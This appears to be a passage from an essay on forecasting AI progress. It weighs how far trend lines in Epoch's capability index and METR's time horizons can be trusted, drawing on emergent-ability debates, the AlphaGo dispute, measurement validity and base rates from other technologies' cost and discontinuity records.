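Model scores suggest that progress sped up before September. The best non-reasoning score barely rose in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024. It then rose by ten points from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 a year. Epoch's figure of six points a year for non-reasoning models is an average over both periods. GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with an interval of 121 to 130, so the flat year may be partly an error. But non-reasoning models were probably also improving faster by mid-2024, perhaps because developers were already using more reinforcement learning.

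Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that the division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is imprecise. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models spend more computation on each answer and trained them to reason at length. The report fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and judged each by how well it predicted later data. Separate lines for the two groups did best on three measures (the index, METR's horizons and a combined maths score). On those three, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

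Several other curves did nearly as well on each measure, including some on which progress keeps accelerating. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore much stronger than the evidence about whether progress moved once to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating. The three measures are also not independent confirmations, since they cover many of the same models and two of them use some of the same maths tests.

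The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which may differ from their training conditions. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily go undetected. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can check answers, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

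*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the best reason for caution about all such breaks. Ho's team simulated data in which progress never sped up, and their method still detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, they estimated that progress after April 2024 was 1.95 times as fast as before, just under the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

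Growth in METR's time horizons sped up, but the horizons didn't jump when reasoning models arrived. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024. The reasoning model o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September, and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October. The horizons rose above the earlier trend later. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from June 2024, it would have been about 102 minutes when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. METR measured 289 minutes, and the low end of its confidence interval, 109 minutes, was also above that projection.

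### The forecast from September 2024

Ho's team also tested a forecast made just before reasoning models arrived. They took the capabilities of the best models up to the start of September 2024, drew a straight line through them and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated progress. The team thinks reasoning models were probably the reason, since every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose the worst possible starting date, so forecasts from most other dates should have done better.

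That is a fairly good result for a method that ignores causes, but it covers only one year. The error from a wrong rate grows the further ahead a forecaster looks. A forecast using the paper's rate from before April 2024 would fall behind by about 0.34 units a year, or about one unit after three years, which is nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The same pattern appears in time horizons. Under the paper's formula, the rates before and after the break correspond to horizons that double about every 6.4 and 3.3 months, respectively. These doubling times agree well with METR's figures, but some agreement was inevitable because Ho's team fitted the formula to METR's data. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by less than four and the faster one by more than twelve.

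### What continued in each case

| Trend and change of method | Level | Direction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings, new hardware and search, to 2018 | Yes, apart from a four-year jump in 2008 | Yes | Roughly, with a flat spell after 2008 |
| Chess ratings, neural scoring | Unknown | Yes | Probably at least as fast |
| Image recognition, 2012 | No, a jump of three to six years | Yes | No, much faster |
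| Training compute, around 2010 | Yes | Yes | No, the doubling time fell from 20 months to six |
| Epoch index, 2024 | Nearly, with a jump of about nine months | Yes | No, about twice as fast |
| Time horizons, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No, about twice as fast |

The trends kept their direction through every change of method, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Most of these series record the best result so far, which can't get worse, so the only real risk to their direction is a long stall. When ratings on the Swedish chess list drifted downwards, Grace treated this as a fault in the list, since the older programs still existed.

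Quantitative forecasts depend on a trend's rate, which changed in most of the cases. It rose in every case that involved a large change in how researchers built AI. This is weak evidence that the next new method will also speed up progress, which would make extending the current trend a cautious forecast, because people tend to call something a new paradigm when it has made progress faster. The table leaves out the many other methods that researchers tried and that added nothing, so it is little help in estimating how often developers look for a new method and fail to find one.

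### The series that people kept

Grace gives an example of how much the choice of problems can affect measured progress. Programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems look for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. In the field's regular competitions, the time these programs needed fell by 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on the type of problem. But the researcher João Marques-Silva collected problems to illustrate how fast the programs had improved, and the time needed for one of them fell from more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 1996. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than collections assembled afterwards, and problems chosen early more than those chosen once progress was visible.

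Trends that showed little progress are easier to forget, so people are less likely to cite them when discussing whether AI trends survive changes of method. A researcher whom Grace consulted pointed out that in 1979 one graduate student's program could extract about 40 percent of the facts from news stories on certain subjects, and that systems 35 years later extracted around 65 percent. The researcher warned that the two figures weren't comparable, but his general impression was of very slow progress, even though the field had adopted statistical methods and far more data.

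A series can also drop out because systems built with a new method can't be scored meaningfully on the old tests. Epoch says its study of reasoning models was limited by the number of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models. A benchmark qualifies only if both the old and the new systems can get a meaningful score on it. When no benchmark qualifies, the case is missing from any list of trends that continued or broke. The surviving series therefore tend to come from changes mild enough that the old tests still worked.

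A trend may continue even if none of its components last. Between 2023 and 2026, the models at the top of Epoch's index changed, developers trained them in new ways, and harder benchmarks replaced ones that had become too easy. Because the index shows only the total, it can rise steadily while one method stops producing gains and another takes over. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* claims this happened when reasoning models arrived. The data can't show how far the old method would have gone, because Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the line for non-reasoning models ends in February 2025.

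### Extrapolating a succession of methods

A defender of trend lines can accept all this and say that it doesn't matter, because a forecaster usually wants to know what the best systems will be able to do, whichever method produces them. Developers keep looking for new methods and move their money to whatever works, so a trend across successive methods already includes the effect of replacing them. Someone in 1985 who wanted to predict how strong chess programs would be in 2005 would have done well to assume a gain of 50 points a year and ignore arguments about which kind of search would win. A trend for one method would have been less useful, because that method might have been obsolete long before then.

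A trend's survival through past changes of method is a good argument that it will continue when there have been many such changes, so that their effects average out. Chess software improved dozens of times over four decades, and steadily faster computers supplied about half the progress regardless of what programmers did. METR's record begins in 2019 and includes perhaps two major changes, the growth of models trained on huge quantities of text and the arrival of reasoning models. The next two years might bring one more or none.

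The argument also favors the long-run rate. If the point is to average over good and bad periods, the forecaster should use the whole record, and METR's horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from the period since reasoning models appeared, and extrapolating it for two years gives a horizon about nine times as long as the seven-month rate does.

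Some evidence favors using the recent rate. Epoch's index rose along a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, and METR found that Anthropic sped up again after October 2025, which suggests that even the recent rate may be too slow. But using the recent rate on these grounds assumes that the current way of building AI will keep producing gains, and averaging over successive methods was supposed to avoid that assumption.

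## How the choice of measure makes a trend look smooth or broken

Epoch AI's researchers found that progress sped up in 2024 on three measures but not on a fourth. The measures cover many of the same models, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the measures themselves. A forecaster who sees a jump or a bend in a chart therefore has to work out whether it reflects a change in AI progress or the way the systems were scored.

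### Emergent abilities

Researchers first had this argument about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. In one of its examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit sum wrong, and accuracy then rose steeply in the version with 13 billion parameters. If many abilities appear this way, a forecaster could predict a model's loss accurately and still not foresee what the model will be able to do.

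Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from harsh scoring. Many of the tests used exact match, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of getting each token right | 5-token answer all right | 50-token answer all right |
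|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |

On the long answers, the first model seems unable to do the task, the second barely able, and the third able more often than not, while the same three models improve steadily on the short answers.

Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the token changes needed to correct each answer, and the jump became a gradual improvement. They also tried exact match with many more questions and found that the smaller models got a few right, which a short test had missed. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Wei's team had partly anticipated this, warning that exact match could hide gradual gains and finding that the loss improved on several tasks while accuracy stayed flat.

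These results are good evidence that abilities don't arrive without warning, but much weaker evidence that usefulness grows smoothly. A 50-token command with one wrong token may not run at all, so the last column of the table, where the jump is real, matters to anyone who needs such commands. Similarly, an accountant can't use a sum that is off by one digit, even if the measure gives it partial credit. A forecaster can predict the jump from per-token accuracy only if she also knows how many tokens have to be right and whether the model can catch its own mistakes, and for most real jobs nobody knows either.

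Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test results against each model's pretraining loss instead of its size. On several tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then improved, even under scoring that gives partial credit.

### Other choices that change the shape

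Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that if exact match and partial credit give a trend different shapes, we cannot yet say which shape is the true one. To say how fast AI is improving, researchers need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis accepts that benchmarks usually rank models correctly, but a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

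In the extreme version of his argument, relabeling the vertical axis with the date on which the best system reached each level turns any record that only ever rises into a perfectly straight line, however the systems improved. The chart predicts nothing, because no one can label the levels that no system has reached.

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis is a milder case. On a linear axis, an exponential seems to turn sharply upward near its latest point, whenever it is drawn. METR put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, and the best models now finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall, GPT-4 would sit a sixth of a millimetre above the bottom, and all the progress would seem to have happened in the past year. A chart from early 2024, with its top at ten minutes, would have had the same upturn at its right-hand edge. A logarithmic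 axis avoids this illusion by treating every doubling as an equal step, which is a claim about difficulty that may be false.

The success rate a chart requires also matters. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, noting that METR's main chart requires only 50 percent success. He expects plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80 percent, and more at 95. METR's formula, applied to the curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, would put the 95 percent horizon at about two minutes, compared with 27 minutes at 80 percent.

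That last figure depends as much on the curve as on the model. METR's curve has only two adjustable values, so its middle and its ends can't move separately. As METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. A model could therefore appear to have declined without getting worse at any task.

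Measuring horizons at a fixed success rate also ignores that people, like models, become less reliable on longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares models with human reliability at each task length. On that basis, it estimated that models would reach human-level horizons in early 2026, or in late 2026 with a stronger human comparison. The figure in the title is about 844,000 years. Horizons can get this long because they grow toward infinity as a model approaches human reliability at every task length. The author doesn't trust the human data enough to make an accurate prediction from it, and offers the exercise as a warning against reading METR's fixed-rate trends too literally.

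Spending more on computation can raise a model's score, and so move its point on a trend graph, without any change in the model. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the contest's spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation.

Changing the harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, can also make a trend look broken. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The higher score may be the better guide to what customers can get out of the model, but ARC Prize uses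 the lower one for comparisons. A trend line that switched from one harness to the other would show a jump even if the model had not changed.

A trend's shape also depends on which models are included. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's study of Anthropic. Anthropic's released models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including its unreleased models rules out that reading and shows the roughly twofold speed-up that METR reported.

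### AlphaGo

The best-known dispute about a jump in AI is also between an inside and an outside view. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance in sudden leaps, treats AlphaGo as an example of one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects mostly continuous progress, replies, roughly, that jumps happen in areas where few people have invested much effort, such as Go before DeepMind worked on it, and that AI as a whole is no longer such an area.

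The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on the measure. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a veteran professional, with a four-stone head start. Programs had been improving by one stone a year, which implied an even game with him in about 2017. By that measure, AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol came about a year early, and the true lead was larger because Lee was by then a much stronger player than Ishida. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that programs might need another ten years to beat the top players, and AlphaGo did it eight years sooner than that.

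DeepMind's own ratings of AlphaGo rose in an almost exactly straight line. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) rated the October 2015 version at 3,144 points, the version that beat Lee at 3,739, and the version that beat leading professionals online around New Year 2017 at 4,858. The gain was a little under 120 points a month in both periods. At that pace, a program goes from winning a quarter of its games against a given opponent to winning three quarters in about three and a half months. The public saw only a few match results, which are all-or-nothing, like exact-match scores.

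In 2022 Scott Alexander described the dispute on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One commenter conceded that a chart of Go ratings inside DeepMind from 2014 to 2018 would have been continuous, and took this as a reason to distrust Christiano's whole approach. The commenter argued that, with enough freedom to choose the measure, the group and the period, people can always find something afterwards that "a straight line (more or less) fits".

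The objection is a good one, as DeepMind's ratings illustrate. The line has only three points, all from one company, and would have been no use to an outsider in 2014, because earlier programs had improved far more slowly. Another commenter added that researchers had published AlphaGo's main ingredients years before. On this view, DeepMind's achievement was to combine them, and charting each ingredient's progress would not have shown when someone would do that.

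The objection is weaker against a measure that researchers chose in advance and then kept. METR published its time horizon measure in March 2025 and kept adding new models, so later points could have fallen far from the trend line. But METR also changed the tasks later, which restores some of the objection's force.

### What METR's hours measure

Even a measure chosen in advance may not measure what people think it does. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. Fithian and Drew Nguyen break it into questions for the time horizon, including whether the tasks resemble real work, whether human time predicts which tasks AI systems find hard, and whether a tenfold increase means the same thing everywhere on the scale. They assume the tasks are realistic and test the other two questions.

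A task's difficulty can be estimated from which AI systems solved it. The time humans need for a task predicts this difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon goes from four minutes to 15 has gained almost two doublings, or about a year of progress at the seven-month pace, yet its chances of success on tasks of any given length have barely changed.

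Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system, with no reference to hours, and rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's line therefore seems to be a good record of general ability at software tasks, with labels in hours that are partly wrong. Corrected horizons would rise faster between two and 30 minutes, so some of the line's smoothness comes from METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly in tasks longer than those they studied, which take people up to about 30 hours. METR's new tasks are in that range.

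Their data also suggest why models fail. If a model ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, like the token-by-token risk in the table above, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.5 it is less than a tenth. When an AI system attempts the same task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail 83 percent of the time. METR's curve would imply about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. Models seem able to do some tasks and not others for reasons other than length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a constant-risk curve and METR's curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The models ranked in much the same order under both, and the paper treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that give little evidence of how models solve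 problems.

Critics have concentrated on the tasks and the people METR timed. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, makes several complaints:

- On the half of the tasks that METR rated messiest, and so most like real work, no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time.
- METR had only about three successful human attempts per task for the largest group of tasks, mostly by people in its staff's professional network.
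- METR paid those people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed.
- About a third of the tasks in the collection that METR drew on have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

If hourly pay slowed everyone down equally, it would lengthen the horizons without changing the doubling time, like the consistent errors that ErnestScribbler tested. Memorised answers are more worrying because newer models may have seen more of them, which would steepen the trend. The messiness result is harder to interpret. METR's researchers think messier tasks also tend to take longer, which probably explains part of the gap, and a lower success rate doesn't by itself imply slower progress.

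*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, goes further and calls the vertical axis arbitrary. They think GPT-4 could have a horizon of 30 seconds on one reasonable set of questions and 20 minutes on another. Some activities, such as songwriting, have no typical length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years. Their conclusion that nobody can use the graph to make predictions seems too strong, since a consistent set of tasks can show a trend even if another set would have put it higher or lower. Comparing horizons across sets is risky, though. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* finds no sense in which the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt reflect a longer time horizon, and so questions whether horizon length measures anything important about how capable an agent is.

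METR has also found areas, such as video understanding, where human time is a poor guide to AI success. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. (On Opus 4.5's curve the multiplier is about 1.5.) METR found similar trends in several other areas, but Witkin replied in the comments on Transformer that this is weak confirmation, because many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times and artificial tasks, and AI companies train for all of them.

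Small samples make the latest points on METR's trend easy to shift. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to four in 2025, a range with only 14 tasks. A company could have raised the longest measured horizon by training its model for a handful of similar tasks. In the comments, one reader answered that many other curves also fit the data and still give exponential growth, while another noted that the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher reports that correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20 percent drop is only about five weeks of progress, but the results become more sensitive to modelling choices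 as models solve more of the tasks.

The problem of two curves through the same points also occurs in METR's actual data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves that match the results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Work inside AI companies

A benchmark can be consistent and still mislead if real work differs from its tasks. Ramez Naam argues this in *The Real World vs the Graphs* using internal records from OpenAI and Google. He compares them with horizons that are 33 and 41 times longer. METR did not measure those horizons. They come from a rule of thumb that the 80 percent horizon doubles with every five additional points on a capability index.

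If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at the 3.6-month pace. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly closes such gaps. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

The answer depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these four figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons.

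| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

On this calculation, Naam is right that the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. The 50 percent horizon grew faster than METR's long-run trend since 2019 but slower than its recent trend. The agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80 percent horizons are extrapolations, since they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. The contrast between the two horizons is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

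Naam's critics can also reply that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If the work were split equally between the two, the average would be 52 percent. If researchers came to trust the agents and gave them four coding tasks for every monitoring task, the average would fall to 36 percent, even though the agents had got no worse at either kind of task. The internal record has the realism that METR's tasks lack, but it lacks the fixed set of tasks that makes a trend comparable from month to month.

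METR tried to get some of the benefits of both pass-or-fail and graded measures with its judgment tasks of November 2026. Its staff judged none of the models' evaluation designs useful, so the success rate was zero, but Newsroom America reports that they also graded the work. The best models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". The grades show a good deal of progress where the success rate shows none, much as in the dispute about emergence. For someone who wants to know when AI systems will design METR's evaluations, the success rate matters more today, but the grades are more likely to give a warning before it rises. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

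### How people came to trust thermometers

All these tests compare one imperfect measure with another, because nobody can measure an AI system's true capability directly. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

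In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without already knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that a body has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of a good type should at least give the same reading. He built mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass, and their readings differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Thermometers that used air at different densities gave nearly the same readings, so he preferred air, though he didn't claim to know that air expands evenly.

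METR's two task sets allow a similar check, since METR built them by the same method. Switching sets changed the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 by a third or more, so horizons behave more like Regnault's mercury thermometers than his air ones. The two sets' doubling times agree better, differing by about a fifth whether the trend is fitted to models released since 2023 or since 2024.

Comparing instruments can't reveal an error they all share, which is Witkin's point about benchmarks in other areas. Physicists eventually tied temperature to a theory of heat, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability. In Chang's history, though, people began measuring temperature without a theory. They started from their own sense of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly matched it, and later used the instruments to correct that sense. For example, well water feels warm in winter and cool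 in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. For AI, the closest equivalent to touch is skilled people's judgment of whether a system's work is useful to them. Those judgments currently match METR's line in showing that the systems are improving, but differ from it on how much the systems can already do.

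## How often trends persist in other technologies

METR's record covers fewer than eight years, and nobody has a good theory of why horizons grow. Forecasters can instead ask how often similar trends have continued. Car insurers treat new drivers in the same way, starting from the accident rate of people their age and adjusting it as each driver's own record grows. Statisticians call such a starting frequency a base rate. For AI trends, forecasters usually look for a base rate in the history of other technologies, some of which have much longer records.

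### Costs of other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. The researchers tested forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means they fitted each formula to the data available by some past year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed.

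Two of their six formulas are well known. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, so costs fell steadily whether the researchers plotted them against time or production. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast badly.

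AI forecasters also have trouble telling whether progress follows time or compute. Training compute has grown exponentially since 2010, so a chart of progress against time looks much like a chart of progress against compute. The forecasts would differ only if compute growth slowed, in which case Moore's law would predict that progress continues and Wright's law would predict that it slows too. Checking one forecast against the other does little to guard against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

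Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be when forecasters extrapolate trends in technology costs. From a set of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The effect of a shock persists, so if a shortage raises the price of solar panels, the next forecast starts from the higher price. In METR's straight-line fit, by contrast, an AI model's deviation from the line is assumed to be temporary.

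The random walk gives a formula for the error:

E² / K² = (m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

E² is the expected squared error in the logarithm, K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The first τ accounts for future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The term τ²/m accounts for error in estimating the drift, and it grows with the square of τ and shrinks as the record lengthens. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about K.

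Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next. The model fitted well once they added one parameter for this carry-over, with the same value for every technology. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had less data at those horizons.

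They then applied the method to solar panels, using 33 years of data in which prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year. They expected the fall to continue and put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent.

The researchers dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, after looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Nuclear and solar power both began in the 1950s. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. The results therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and they overstate how confidently someone in 1960 could have expected a new technology to improve.

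### The formula applied to time horizons

To use the formula on METR's line, a forecaster has to make some assumptions. The record from 2019 to 2026 contains seven yearly changes, so m is 7. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in logarithms. For the size of the shocks, the forecaster can use another of Farmer and Lafond's findings, that technologies which improve faster also have larger shocks:

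K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

This gives a K of about 0.92. Two years ahead, the right side of the error formula is 6/4 × (2 + 4/7), or about 3.9. The typical error is K times the square root of that, about 1.8 in natural logarithms, or a factor of six. From 40 hours, the seven-month doubling trend reaches about 430 hours in two years, and a typical error either way gives a range of 70 to 2,600 hours.

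METR's points lie close to their line, so the real shocks may be smaller. The last column below halves K.

| Years ahead | Growth on the seven-month trend | Typical error, K = 0.92 | Typical error, K = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3-fold | Factor of 3.3 | Factor of 1.8 |
| 2 | 11-fold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 2.5 |
| 5 | 380-fold | Factor of 27 | Factor of 5 |

Expected growth increases faster than the error, so forecasts further ahead are more reliable about whether horizons will lengthen but less accurate about how long they will be. A sixfold error equals being about 18 months early or late. The carry-over between years would raise the error to about ninefold.

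These numbers are rough, because METR's series grew faster than any technology in the dataset behind the rule for K. The fastest of those, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year in logarithms. The formula also can't be applied to the faster trend since 2024, because it needs more than three yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond found that the longest available records gave the best forecasts, which favors the seven-month rate. But that holds only if a technology's drift stays roughly the same, and METR's horizons began growing faster in 2024.

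### Sudden jumps

A random walk with modest shocks leaves out rare large jumps, which researchers at AI Impacts went looking for. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses the same scale as the group's chess and AlexNet studies, on which a jump worth ten years of earlier progress is moderate and one worth a hundred years is large. A jump is robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend. AI Impacts (2015) gives these counts for 38 trends, on a page its researchers last updated in 2021:

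| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 12 (32%) |

Ten events caused the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers chose trends in which they suspected jumps, so they call their result a loose upper bound. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that perhaps a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test, which would be 8 percent of the 50.

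*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that large, robust jumps occur about once per trend per thousand years. That is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because the size of a jump is measured in years of progress at the earlier pace. A moderate jump is at least ten years of progress. At METR's long-run rate, that is 17 doublings, which would take the time horizon from 40 hours to almost six million. A new model that multiplied the horizon by 100 overnight would transform what people could do with AI but still fall well short of a moderate jump.

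Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts found this pattern with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In 1987 a new superconductor raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the record's average rise went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

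Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures of a product's overall performance had 0.3. METR's horizon looks more like the second type. But like the jumpy trends, it has an entry requirement, because a system has to be able to run commands on a computer to do METR's tasks. Aeroplanes, for example, improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, since none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liners.

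### Curves that must bend

Another reason to distrust a trend line is that nothing grows exponentially forever. Bacteria multiply until they reach the edge of the dish, when the curve flattens into an S-shape. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* applies this to AI, listing limits on computer chips, algorithms, training data, the pace of experiments and the predictability of the world. Any one of these would end exponential growth, and the post predicts that the curve will flatten around the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten.

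AI progress will almost certainly slow eventually, but the post's argument about where it will slow is much weaker. One commenter replied that people learn from far less data than AI models do, so better algorithms must be possible, and that the curve might flatten far above human ability. The post also relied on a shortage of training text, but much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which doesn't need more human writing.

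Scott Alexander answered the general argument in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential ends, but points out that this doesn't tell anyone when, and that forecasters often expect trends to level off sooner than they do. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling. Successive editions of the World Energy Outlook predicted that yearly additions of solar power would stop growing, but they kept growing.

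His third example is the S-curve that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted to METR's data in February 2026. The curve's inflection point, where an S-curve reaches half its final height, was 6 June 2025. The longest horizons METR had measured by that date were about an hour and a half, so the curve would flatten at roughly three hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same month as the paper.

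The S-curve fit the existing data much better than METR's exponential. But the researchers measured each curve's errors in absolute time, so a few recent models with long horizons dominated the result. They also said that data alone could not rule out either curve, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Alexander presents their curve as a firmer prediction than they did.

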